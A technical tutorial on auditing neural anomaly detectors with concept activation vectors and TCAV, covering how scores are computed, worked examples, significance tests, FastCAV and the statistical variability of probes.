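# Auditing an anomaly detector with human-interpretable concept probes

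## What anomaly detectors learn and what a concept audit asks

An anomaly detector is a model that gives each input an anomaly score, a number for how unusual the input is, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Banks use these models on card payments, factories on photographs of finished parts, and hospitals on scans. Many detectors are neural networks, made of layers that each turn their input into a new list of numbers, called activations. The score doesn't show why an input was flagged. A metal part may score high because it has a scratch or because the lamp above the conveyor has moved. A concept audit is a way to find out which. The auditor picks a pattern that people can name, then tests whether the network represents it and whether it affects the score.

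### How detectors score an input

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from what is normal for the task. If p⁺(x) is the density of normal data at a point x, the anomalies are the points where p⁺(x) is at or below some small value. A natural anomaly score would be −log p⁺(x), which rises as the density falls. Nobody knows p⁺ for photographs of metal parts, so a detector has to estimate it, directly or indirectly, from examples.

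The examples an anomaly detector learns from are mostly normal. Faults are rare, experts have to label them by hand, and the recorded ones seldom cover everything that can go wrong. Designers therefore usually train the detector on unlabelled data that they assume is nearly all normal. If the data includes enough scratched parts that nobody noticed, the detector may learn to treat scratches as normal.

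An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses the input into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation of the input from that code. Training minimizes the difference between the input and the rebuilt copy. The anomaly score is the error that remains, s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the copy. A short code has room only for patterns that recur in the training data, so a scratch should be missing from the copy and show up as error. But some autoencoders rebuild anomalies well too. Ruff and colleagues trained an autoencoder on each category of MVTec AD, a benchmark of photographs of 15 industrial products and materials. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, was 0.95 for bottles but only 0.37 for carpet, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

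One-class networks measure distance to a centre. The best-known, Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), maps each input x to a point φ(x) and scores it by s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖², the squared distance to a fixed centre c. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes, designers first train an autoencoder on normal data and set c to the average of its codes. They then discard the decoder and train the encoder to bring the normal examples as close to c as possible. A network that sends every input to c would trivially meet this objective, so designers need extra constraints to rule it out. *One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs* (2025) applies the same squared distance to intrusion detection. The method may work poorly where the normal data are complicated, according to the survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*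 (2020).

PatchCore, a widely used detector for industrial images, keeps a store of normal examples. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, took a network that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left it unchanged. The network turns each small patch of an image into a vector. PatchCore collects the patch vectors of the defect-free images in a memory bank and thins them out to a subset that still covers the rest. For a new image it finds the nearest stored neighbour of every patch and takes the largest of these distances:

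s* = max over patches p of ( min over stored vectors m of ‖z_p − m‖ )

Here z_p is the vector of patch p. A final adjustment raises the score if the nearest stored neighbour is itself rare among the normal patches. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), which uses a variant of this score, reports that the bank holds about 200,000 vectors before thinning for a typical category of 200 to 300 images. It also explains that the score uses the maximum over patches because industrial defects tend to be small and local, and with a maximum a single odd patch is enough to raise the score.

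Out-of-distribution detectors flag inputs unlike a classifier's training data so that the classifier can abstain. They compute a score from the classifier's outputs or inner layers. A simple score could be one minus the highest class probability. If the classifier's highest probability is 0.55, for "dolphin", the score is 0.45. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) uses the opposite convention, where a higher score means a more normal input, so readers comparing papers need to check which convention each one uses.

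Some detectors do learn from labelled abnormal cases. The simplest train on both normal and abnormal examples and output a probability that the input is abnormal. Deep SAD is a compromise that keeps the centre c of the one-class network. It minimises the squared distance to c for normal examples and the inverse of that distance for labelled anomalies, which pushes them away. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* notes that a few labels can help a one-class model even with kinds of anomaly that the labels do not include. Many published concept audits concern networks trained with labels, including the eye-disease model in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced concept activation vectors. Training such a network to tell sick from healthy encourages it to learn the signs of disease. Training only on healthy cases does not, so a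 good audit result for a network trained with labels is weak evidence about a detector trained without abnormal cases.

### What accuracy and heatmaps leave open

A high AUROC shows that anomalies in one test set tend to score higher than normal inputs, but not which shared features the network responds to. Ruff and colleagues tested detectors on handwritten digits to which they had added vertical stripes. A kernel density estimator (which scores a point by how thinly the training data lie around it), a one-class network and an autoencoder all reached an AUROC of 1, but explanations of their scores differed. The density estimator responded to the stripes and to parts of the digit, the one-class network mostly to vertical edges, and the autoencoder also to stray marks in the corners of the image. AUROC on striped digits cannot distinguish these strategies, though testing on a different kind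 of anomaly probably would.

Heatmaps showed the differences by colouring each pixel according to how much it contributed to the score. They work well when the detector reacts to the wrong part of an image, but less well when it reacts to the right part and several patterns overlap there. A scratch, for example, is a long thin shape, a bright line, a sharp edge and a break in the texture, all in the same pixels, so if the heatmap highlights it, the detector could be reacting to any of these.

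Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, ran into this limit with a simple detector that compares images pixel by pixel. On MVTec AD, the heatmaps fell largely on the real defect, with the remainder scattered over the background. They found that this remainder came mostly from very fine detail only after they also broke the score down by spatial frequency. Because the detector relied on this detail, switching to a smoother resizing method, which removes it, raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%. PatchCore also lost some accuracy. The problem is common. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every model in its study was right for the wrong reasons in at least some cases.

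Kim and colleagues add two practical complaints about heatmaps. Each map covers only one picture, so a person has to look through many of them to reach a general conclusion. The user also cannot choose which pattern a map picks up, so an auditor cannot use one to ask specifically about scratches.

### Concept, concept set, contrast set and probe

Suppose a factory inspects metal parts with a detector and wants to know whether the detector responds to scratches. The scratch is the concept, a pattern that people can name and recognise. The auditor defines it with examples rather than a formula or written description. These examples, say fifty photographs of scratched parts, form the concept set. They need not come from the detector's training data, and the number can be small. Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with 30 images from a search engine.

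The contrast set holds examples without the concept, here photographs of parts with no scratch. It needs to be chosen as carefully as the concept set, because the probe will pick up any difference between the two. If an engineer photographed the scratched parts by hand and the factory camera took the clean ones, the "scratch" probe may detect the hand-held camera instead. Kim and colleagues used random images as their contrast set. For the factory, photographs of clean parts of the same model under the same lamp would isolate the scratch better. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) analyses the choice of contrast set mathematically and concludes that the result can depend strongly on this "rather arbitrary" choice, which earlier work had largely overlooked.

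The concept probe is a small model, usually a linear classifier. The auditor runs the scratched and clean sets through the detector, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to distinguish scratched from clean using only those activations. Training the probe does not change the detector. A linear probe also gives the auditor a direction in activation space that points from "clean" towards "scratched", called the concept activation vector (CAV).

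A concept can also be a harmless pattern that people can name, such as glare, dust on the lens or the angle of the part. An auditor who probes for these usually hopes to find that they do not affect the anomaly score.

### Three questions for an audit

The auditor can then ask whether the detector encodes the concept, uses it, and catches the cases that show it. For example, a detector encodes scratches if a probe can read them from its activations. It uses them if changing the scratch, in the image or in the activations, changes the anomaly score. It catches them if scratched parts score above the threshold.

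A detector's network can encode a concept that has little effect on the anomaly score. PatchCore's network was trained on ImageNet rather than on metal parts, but it may well represent thin bright lines, and a probe would then find them. The score, however, depends on distances to the memory bank. If the normal parts carry fine tool marks that resemble scratches, a scratched patch has a close neighbour in the bank and adds little to the score. The score also depends on the largest patch distance, so changes in other patches may not affect it. For example, if a part has a dent at distance 5 from the bank and a scratch at distance 3, deepening the scratch until its distance is 3.5 leaves the score at 5. Kim and colleagues also separated encoding from use when they studied classifiers. Their probe finds a concept's direction, and a separate calculation measures how the output responds to a small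 step along it. They also warned that a set of randomly chosen images still yields a direction, so the existence of a CAV does not by itself show that the network encodes the concept.

A detector can use a concept and still miss the cases that show it. Suppose clean parts score about 6, a scratch adds 2, and the threshold is 10. Every scratch raises the score, but scratched parts reach only about 8, so the factory ships them all. The position of the threshold often has little to do with the concept. Ruff and colleagues describe a fraud team that can handle only a fixed number of alarms a day. Whether a suspicious payment is flagged then depends on how many others score higher. To find out whether the detector catches the cases, the auditor needs cases known to show the concept and has to count how many the detector flags at the threshold in actual use.

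The inference also fails in the other direction, because a detector can catch scratched parts without using the scratch. For instance, the machine that scratches the parts may also leave them slightly out of position. A detector can also use patterns that nobody wants it to flag. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, split PatchCore's deviations from normal into separate features and switched these off one at a time. In one normal image of a can, removing a feature that a language model had described as glossy glare cut the anomaly score by 29%. This example was hand-picked, and the average effect of a feature was much smaller.

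*A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) describes a similar mismatch in card fraud. The bank wants to stop people who obtain money or goods dishonestly, but its detector may capture only unusually large payments or payments from new places. The explanation for an alarm may then cite the hour, because the payment took place at midnight. The bank's definition of fraud, the detector's criteria and the explanation can each be accurate in its own terms and still describe different things. A concept audit that answers only one of its questions can lead to the same confusion.

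### Why detectors are harder to audit than classifiers

Kim and colleagues' standard example is a classifier with an output for "zebra". The auditor uses zebra photographs to test whether a step towards "striped" raises that output. An anomaly detector produces a single score, with no separate output for "scratched part". Scratches, dents, stains and changes of lighting all affect that score, so the auditor has to isolate the effect of one pattern on it.

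Harmless variation may take up much of that total. De Santis and colleagues used a language model that can read images to label the 64 features they extracted for each product category. On average, it labeled about 22 as signs of an anomaly and about 41 as distractions, such as ordinary variation in appearance. These labels are guesses, with no ground truth for individual features, but in aggregate they agreed with how the scores changed when the researchers edited the features.

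The form of the score also complicates a concept audit. A higher classifier output for "zebra" indicates a stronger match to that class. But a one-class network's score is a distance from a centre, so the same step towards "scratched" can raise one part's score and lower another's, depending on which side of the centre each part lies.

Examples are also scarce. MVTec AD has 1,725 test images for its 15 categories, or about 115 each, including normal images and several types of defect. Across the 40 categories in their main test, De Santis and colleagues had a median of 10 anomalous images per category, which is few for a concept set. When the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, a linear probe can nearly always separate two small sets perfectly, even if they don't differ in any way that matters. Only testing the probe on new examples can reveal that the separation is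 spurious.

More data of the same sort would not remove the difficulty, because anomalies do not form a class of similar things, as zebras do. They share only the fact that they are not normal, which is why Ruff and colleagues hold that labelled anomalies rarely represent all anomalies. An audit for scratches therefore supports conclusions about scratches but not about dents. The auditor also has to think of the pattern beforehand, although the purpose of anomaly detection is to find patterns nobody anticipated.

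Choi and colleagues found that concepts learned to explain a classifier's decisions could not simply be reused to explain those of an out-of-distribution detector, even though the two share a network. They had to learn a new set of concepts that took the detector's own score into account. Reusing the classifier's concepts would have saved the auditor work, because examples are plentiful for classifiers.

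## How a concept probe is run on a detector

Kim and colleagues designed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for classifiers. To audit an anomaly detector, the auditor replaces the class output with the anomaly score, which is easy to do but changes what the result means.

### From example inputs to a direction

The auditor starts with a concept set and a contrast set, such as 60 photographs of scratched parts and 60 of clean ones. If no suitable examples exist, the auditor may have to make them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) uses vibration patterns simulated from domain knowledge to study a network that finds faults in raw vibration signals.

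In an image network, the activations the auditor records often form a grid with several numbers at each position, which Kim and colleagues flatten into one long vector. The vector keeps separate entries for each position, so a probe can pick up where a pattern lies as well as what it is. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that a concept set with stripes on only one side of the image can produce a CAV for stripes on that side rather than for stripes in general. If every scratch in the concept set runs along the left edge of the part, the probe may miss scratches on the right.

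A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. For activations a, it computes w·a + b, which should be positive for scratched parts and negative for clean ones. The vector w is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the scratched side. Rescaling w to length 1 gives the CAV, v. In the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*, Li suggests logistic regression or a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Some concepts do not lie along a single direction, and *Concept Gradient* (2022) drops the assumption that they do.

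Kim and colleagues tested the classifier on a held-out set one third the size of the training set. Nicolson and colleagues report that such classifiers typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy. If the concept and non-concept sets are equal in size, accuracy near 50% means the probe has found no usable direction in that layer.

Another check is to sort new photographs by how closely their activations align with v and inspect the top few. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, which may relate to the suits or ties that chief executives wear. In the factory, this check could reveal that a probe detects the hand-held camera instead of the intended concept.

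### From a direction to a TCAV score

Let f(x) be the activations of input x at the chosen layer, and let h_k be the function that the remaining layers compute from them to produce the output for class k. Kim and colleagues use the logit, the raw output before the network converts it to a probability. The sensitivity of class k to the concept at x is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h_k(f(x) + εv) − h_k(f(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

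The gradient ∇h_k points in the direction in which the output rises fastest. As Li explains, S(x) is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is greater. For a photograph of a zebra, a positive value means that a small step towards "striped" raises the "zebra" output.

Kim and colleagues then count how often this happens among X_k, the inputs with label k:

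TCAV score = (number of x in X_k with S(x) > 0) / (number of x in X_k)

If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive derivative, the TCAV score is 0.8. Each photograph counts the same whether its derivative is large or tiny, so the score does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the output. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues explain in *Best of both worlds* (2021) that TCAV keeps only the sign because nobody knows in advance what scale the derivatives will have. Kim and colleagues note that one could also use the sizes. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes such a variant, the magnitude TCAV score, which is the mean of the derivatives.

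### Replacing the class output with the anomaly score

For a detector, the auditor replaces h_k with s, the anomaly score as a function of the layer's activations a. The derivative becomes ∇s(a)·v, and a positive value means that a small step towards "scratched" raises the anomaly score. Its form depends on the detector:

| Detector | Anomaly score | Derivative along the CAV |
|---|---|---|
| One-class network with centre c | ‖a − c‖² | 2(a − c)·v |
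| PatchCore, without its final adjustment | ‖z − m‖, for the most unusual patch z and its nearest stored vector m | (z − m)·v / ‖z − m‖ |
| Autoencoder with input x and copy x̂ | ‖x − x̂‖² | −2(x − x̂)·u, where u is the change in the copy per unit step along v |
| Out-of-distribution detector using the top class probability p | 1 − p | −∇p·v |

For PatchCore, the probe should learn from the vectors of single patches, some with a scratch and some without. Only the most unusual patch sets the score, so for a part with a deep dent and a faint scratch, the derivative measures how the score changes as the dented patch's vector moves towards "scratched".

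For an autoencoder, the sign of the score's derivative along the CAV is easy to misread. For signals, *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) defines the score as the mean squared error between the original and the copy that the decoder rebuilds from a code z. Moving z along the CAV changes only the copy. Suppose a part has a scratch that the copy lacks. A step towards "scratched" may add some of the scratch to the copy, which reduces the error and makes the derivative negative. But the scratch raised the score because the copy lacked it, so the derivative can be negative even when the detector responds strongly to scratches.

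*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* avoids this difficulty in its heatmaps by treating the copy as fixed when tracing the score back to pixels. That does not help with a probe on the code, because the score cannot change if both the original and the copy are fixed. For an autoencoder, adding the scratch to the photograph and recomputing the score is probably safer.

An out-of-distribution detector reverses the classifier's result. If a step towards "striped" raises the probability of the top class, "zebra", it lowers the anomaly score by the same amount. A concept with a TCAV score of 0.8 for the top probability therefore has a score of 0.2 for the detector, provided no derivative is exactly zero.

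### A worked example

Take a one-class detector whose last layer has only two activations. The centre is (0,0), the score is s(a) = a₁² + a₂², and the CAV for "scratched" is (1,0). The gradient is (2a₁, 2a₂), so the derivative along the CAV is 2a₁. With a threshold of 4, the detector has flagged five inputs:

| Activations | Anomaly score | Derivative towards "scratched" |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 10 | 6 |
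| (2, −1) | 5 | 4 |
| (1, 4) | 17 | 2 |
| (−1, 3) | 10 | −2 |
| (−0.5, 2.5) | 6.5 | −1 |

Three of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. The mean derivative is (6 + 4 + 2 − 2 − 1)/5 = 1.8.

The derivative 2a₁ has the same sign as a₁, so its sign shows only which side of the centre an input lies on. An auditor who overlooks this might conclude that scratches contributed to three of the five alarms. The input (1,4), for example, counts in favour of scratches, though the scratch direction supplies only 1 of its 17 points.

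The count also ignores the size of each derivative. Suppose the first three inputs had been (0.01, 3), (0.01, 4) and (0.01, 5). Their derivatives would each be 0.02, and the TCAV score would still be 0.6. The mean derivative would fall to about −0.59, so it would be negative even though most of the derivatives were positive.

A derivative describes the effect of a very small step, but a real scratch may be a large one. A step of length 3 along the CAV changes each score in the table by 6a₁ + 9, or 27, 21, 15, 3 and 6. All five scores rise, even for the two inputs with negative derivatives, because the step carries those two past the centre and farther from it on the other side.

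Schrouff and colleagues make a related objection for classifiers, that the same derivative can occur whether the probability rises from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. One of their remedies is to remove an amount λ of the concept and measure the difference in output, which for a detector is s(a) − s(a − λv). In the example, the average difference is 0.8 for λ = 1 and −0.4 for λ = 2. Because even the sign depends on λ, an auditor has to justify the value used. A reasonable choice is the average distance along v between scratched and clean parts.

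### Choosing the layer and the inputs

A CAV belongs to one layer, which the auditor has to choose. When Kim and colleagues tested their probes across the layers of image classifiers, probes for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people were more accurate in later layers. A scratch is a simple shape, so an early or middle layer might represent it well, but a concept such as "wrong part" probably needs a later one.

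For a detector, the probed layer's output must also be used to compute the anomaly score. PatchCore takes its patch vectors from an intermediate layer of a larger network, so later layers don't affect the score. *Interpreting Outliers in Time Series Data through Decoding Autoencoder* (2024) applies its explanation methods only to the encoder because it uses the encoder's output to detect outliers. The last layer of a one-class network gives the simple derivative in the worked example, but training pulls normal examples together there, which may make concepts harder to tell apart than in earlier layers.

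Results from different layers can disagree. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs from different layers consistent if adding the earlier one in its layer has the same downstream effect as adding the later one in its layer. They argue that CAVs from different layers cannot in general meet this condition, and recommend computing CAVs for several layers. An auditor who does so should report the results for every layer tested, because picking the best result out of ten layers makes a chance finding more likely.

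In a classifier audit, the auditor averages the probe's results over inputs from one class, such as those labeled "zebra". An anomaly detector has no such class, so the auditor must choose whether to average over flagged inputs, normal inputs or all inputs.

Flagged inputs are the closest match to a class, and they work well for an auditor who wants to explain alarms. They don't include parts that the detector wrongly passed, so an auditor who wants to find out why scratched parts get through needs known scratched parts that scored below the threshold.

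Normal inputs are nearly useless for probing a one-class network, though they seem the natural choice for asking what would happen if a clean part became slightly scratched. The mean derivative over any group of inputs is 2(ā − c)·v, where ā is the group's average activation vector. In the worked example, the flagged inputs average 0.9 in the scratch direction, so their mean derivative is 1.8. Designers place the centre c at the average activation of the normal examples. If the average is still there after training, the mean derivative over normal inputs is zero for scratches, glare and every other concept. When the normal inputs are spread evenly around the centre, about half the derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is near 0.5. An auditor could take this as evidence that the detector ignores scratches, but a detector that catches every scratch would produce the same score.

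Averaging over all inputs has nearly the same problem, since most inputs are normal. With 990 normal inputs and 10 flagged ones, the flagged inputs can shift the TCAV score by at most 0.01.

### Testing for chance results

Even random images yield a CAV, so Kim and colleagues train the concept's CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random examples. Each run produces a TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value at which the concept raises the output as often as it lowers it. The test is two-sided because a concept may also consistently lower the output.

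Testing several hypotheses increases the chance that one of them passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance level α by the number of hypotheses m. Kim and colleagues used m = 2, so at the common level of α = 0.05 a result needs p < 0.025. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras but failed the test. "Striped" ranked as the most important concept wherever the CAVs passed.

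Schrouff and colleagues found that the published software compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which use random images in place of the concept set, rather than with the fixed value 0.5. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) also describes the test this way. Li recommends using at least ten random sets with more than 50 images in each, and if the scores are not normally distributed, a test that does not assume normality.

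Comparing with random CAVs is the better choice for a detector. Suppose a lamp has moved, and all the flagged inputs lie far from the centre in roughly the same direction. A step along almost any CAV then raises nearly all of their anomaly scores or lowers nearly all of them, so a random CAV also tends to get a TCAV score close to 0 or 1. Because the 500 runs share one concept set, even a set of random images can give TCAV scores that fall consistently on one side of 0.5 and differ significantly from it. Random CAVs from many different sets would show that extreme TCAV scores are common here.

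With 500 runs, even a small effect can be statistically significant. If the TCAV scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045, and the mean is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The concept would pass the significance test even though it raises the detector's score for barely more than half the inputs. The auditor should therefore report the TCAV score and the mean derivative along with the p-value.

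Schrouff and colleagues add a permutation test for whether the layer encodes the concept. They resample the examples 100 times and, for each resample, train ten more CAVs after shuffling the labels "concept" and "contrast". The real CAV passes if fewer than 5% of the CAVs trained on shuffled labels classify new examples as well as it does. They also found that the TCAV test can pass a concept that the network does not use.

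None of these tests separates scratches from other faults. If the concept set contains scratched parts and the contrast set clean ones, the CAV may partly represent damage in general, and a detector that responds only to dents might pass. Kim and colleagues address this with relative CAVs, which use other concepts as the contrast set, for example dots and meshes when the concept is stripes. In the factory, the contrast set would be dented and stained parts. A positive derivative would then mean that a small step from "dented or stained" towards "scratched" raises the score.

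### FastCAV

Training 500 classifiers for each concept and layer takes time, because the activation vectors are long. A vector from the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a common image network, has 100,352 entries. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, replace the classifier with a difference of means:

v ∝ mean(concept set) − mean(concept set and contrast set together)

The result is rescaled to length 1. If the two sets are the same size, v points from the average clean part to the average scratched part. For example, if the scratched parts have activations (4,1) and (2,1) and the clean parts have (1,1) and (−1,1), the scratched mean is (3,1) and the overall mean is (1.5,1). Their difference is (1.5,0), which rescales to a CAV of (1,0).

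Under strong assumptions, FastCAV finds the same direction as a standard classifier. If both sets follow Gaussian distributions that spread equally in every direction, FastCAV matches Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical way to separate two groups. A support vector machine gives the Fisher solution computed only on its support vectors, the examples that determine its boundary. When activation vectors have very many dimensions, most examples become support vectors, so the three methods should roughly agree.

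Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with the support vector machine on eight image networks, using 60 concept images and 60 random images per CAV. FastCAV was 46.4 times faster on average and up to 63.6 times faster. Near the output of ResNet50, one CAV took 0.3 seconds instead of 13.8, so 500 runs would take two and a half minutes instead of almost two hours.

In the seven networks for which the slower method finished within four days, the average cosine similarity between the two methods' CAVs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. A similarity of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, which is small for vectors with so many entries but can still change the sign of the gradient's dot product with the CAV when the two are nearly perpendicular. The methods had similar average accuracy on new images and ranked concepts similarly in TCAV tests on classes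 such as "ladybug".

The averages hide some failures. In 2.8% of cases the accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points, usually in FastCAV's favour. But in one layer of a vision transformer, the support vector machine reached 95% and FastCAV only 55%, barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that this happens when the two means are close together relative to the spread of the examples. This could occur with fine scratches on parts that vary a lot in other ways, so the auditor should check FastCAV's accuracy before choosing it for its speed.

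FastCAV's directions also varied less when the random images changed. This is partly because the mean of the concept set stays the same from run to run, and it does not show that the directions are right. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes earlier work that averaged only the concept examples, to reduce the influence of randomly chosen negatives. With photographs from one factory, that average would also include everything that scratched and clean parts have in common.

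These experiments used classifiers. FastCAV needs only activations, so it should also be faster on detectors, but its agreement with other methods may not carry over. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept, but De Santis and colleagues had a median of only 10 anomalous images per category.

### Detectors without gradients or hidden layers

Li notes that TCAV should in theory work for any model that allows a directional derivative. Some detectors have no hidden layers but still meet this condition. Ruff and colleagues explain that many of them, including kernel density estimators and one-class support vector machines, have an exact equivalent in the form of a neural network. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, rebuilt the one-class support vector machine as a layer of distances followed by a step that takes a soft minimum.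 *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* gives the corresponding score for a kernel density estimator with a Gaussian kernel, up to constants:

s(x) = −(1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²)

The xⱼ are the training examples, and γ controls how closely the score follows the smallest squared distance. Its gradient is a weighted average of the vectors 2(x − xⱼ), with the most weight on the nearest examples. The auditor can fit a CAV to the inputs themselves and take the score's derivative along it.

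The rewriting provides a gradient but no learned features. A scratch can appear anywhere on a part and at any angle, so no single direction in pixel space represents "scratched". The approach is more promising for data such as card payments, where each input number already has a meaning, although Li observes that people have seldom applied TCAV to tabular data.

A detector may also have hidden layers but no usable gradient, perhaps because separate software computes the score. If the auditor can change the activations and run the scoring step again, a finite difference can replace the derivative:

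[s(a + εv) − s(a − εv)] / 2ε

For the detector in the worked example, this gives exactly 2a₁, whatever the value of ε. For other detectors, the result depends on ε, so the auditor should try several values.

Detectors built from decision trees need a different approach. An isolation forest scores an input by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest of the data. A very small change in the input usually crosses none of the split points, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, and TCAV would give a score of 0 for nearly any concept. The auditor can instead add the concept to the inputs and average the change in score:

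effect = average over clean inputs x of [s(x with the concept) − s(x)]

For payments, this could mean changing only the hour, to midnight. For photographs, it means drawing scratches on photographs of clean parts. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) defines concept attribution as a score for a concept based on a model's outputs for examples of it, which is broad enough to include such tests. Choi and colleagues also leave the internals alone when they explain out-of-distribution detectors.

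Editing the input works for any detector that returns a score, but the edit can itself be an anomaly. A drawn scratch may have unnaturally sharp edges, and changing only the hour of a payment may create a combination that no customer would produce. As a control, the auditor can use the same software to paste a patch of clean metal onto the part. If the score rises as much as it does for the scratch, the detector is probably responding to the editing.

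If editing is impractical, the auditor could train a neural network to imitate the detector's scores and run TCAV on that network. But the network may produce similar scores using different features, so the original detector may not use the concepts that the network uses.

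## What theory says about the reliability of a probe

A CAV depends on which photographs of scratched and clean parts are drawn, so an auditor who repeats the audit with new photographs gets a slightly different CAV. Statistically, a CAV is a random vector. The variation can be large enough to change the audit's conclusion. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) warn that a user may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and the neutral value of 0.5 in another.

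### How much a CAV varies between draws

Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept set fixed and let the number N of randomly drawn contrast examples grow. They measure a CAV's variability by adding up the variances of all its entries. For CAVs from logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, they prove that this total falls in proportion to 1/N once N is large. If w_N is the weight vector and w_∞ the vector it settles on, then

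√N (w_N − w_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

where Σ does not depend on N. Ten times as many contrast examples therefore cut the variance to a tenth. The derivative at any single input follows the same rule, because it is a linear function of the CAV.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The contrast examples surround the average concept example, so that some of them lie beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's intercept, suitably rescaled, settles to a fixed value as N grows.
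- The weight vector also settles. This is the central assumption, and the theorem takes it as given.
- Extreme activations are rare enough, which is always true if the activations have an upper and a lower limit.

For a detector, the first assumption is doubtful. Scratched parts may lie outside the whole cloud of normal parts, which would explain why the detector flags them. If the contrast set contains only normal parts, there may be a direction in which no normal part lies beyond the average scratched part. The theorem then does not apply, though the variance may well fall at the same rate. The difference of means avoids this problem because its variance is exactly T/N, where T is the total variance of a single contrast example, regardless of where the two sets lie.

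Wenkmann and Garreau tested the 1/N rule on images, tables, text and image–text models, with N between 10 and 300. They fitted curves of the form a/N + b, where b is a remainder that more contrast examples do not reduce. For one layer of ResNet50 the fits were:

| Method | Fitted variance | Reduction from N = 60 to N = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 74% |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 45% |
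| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 7% |

A pure 1/N rule would give 80%. The difference of means comes close, but the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV software, hardly improves, possibly because the software trains it with a procedure that itself involves chance.

The concept set is also a random draw, and for detectors it is usually the smaller one. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues derive the variance of the difference of means when both sets vary:

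total variance = T_contrast / n_contrast + T_concept / n_concept

Suppose individual examples vary equally in both sets, with total variance T. With 50 scratched and 50 clean parts, the CAV's variance is 0.04T. Raising the number of clean parts to 5,000 lowers it to 0.0202T, and no number of clean parts would bring it below 0.02T. With 10 scratched parts, close to what an auditor would have for many of the product categories that De Santis and colleagues used, the variance cannot fall below 0.1T.

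The usual 500 runs do not reveal this part of the variance, because they all share one concept set. The auditor can reveal it by resampling the scratched photographs as well. When Wenkmann and Garreau varied the size of the concept set, larger sets generally gave more stable CAVs in all four kinds of data.

### Why the TCAV score can stay noisy

A more stable CAV does not always give a more stable TCAV score. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the score stayed roughly constant at larger N while the variance of the CAV kept falling. They attribute this largely to borderline inputs, whose derivative is close to zero. The TCAV score counts only the sign of each derivative, and a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign for these inputs.

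Detector audits probably have many borderline inputs, because the flagged cases are a mixture of faults. Suppose a one-class detector has flagged 80 scratched parts and 20 dented ones. The dented parts lie 5 units from the centre in a "dented" direction and 0 units from it in the "scratched" direction. Along a perfect scratch CAV, their derivative is exactly zero, but an estimated CAV always tilts a little towards or away from "dented". If it tilts towards it by 0.01, each dented part has a derivative of 2 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.1, all 20 count as positive, and the TCAV score is 1.0. If it tilts the other way, the score is 0.8. More clean photographs make the tilt smaller, but both directions remain equally likely, so the score is still either 0.8 or 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

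The size of this leftover noise varies greatly. For the ResNet50 layer in the table above, with logistic regression, the fitted variance of the TCAV score levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.04. For a small network that predicts income from census data, with support vector machines, it levels off between 0.23 and 0.31, so a single run on that network provides very little information.

Averaging a score over s independent runs reduces its variance in proportion to 1/s. The number of runs needed differs between audits because the noise depends on the layer, the model and the software. The auditor can estimate it from the standard deviation of the scores in a few dozen trial runs. A standard error of 0.01 takes 100 runs if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 900 if it is 0.3. Independent runs also need separate contrast sets. A factory with 2,000 clean photographs can form 40 separate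 sets of 50, and beyond that the sets overlap and extra runs help less.

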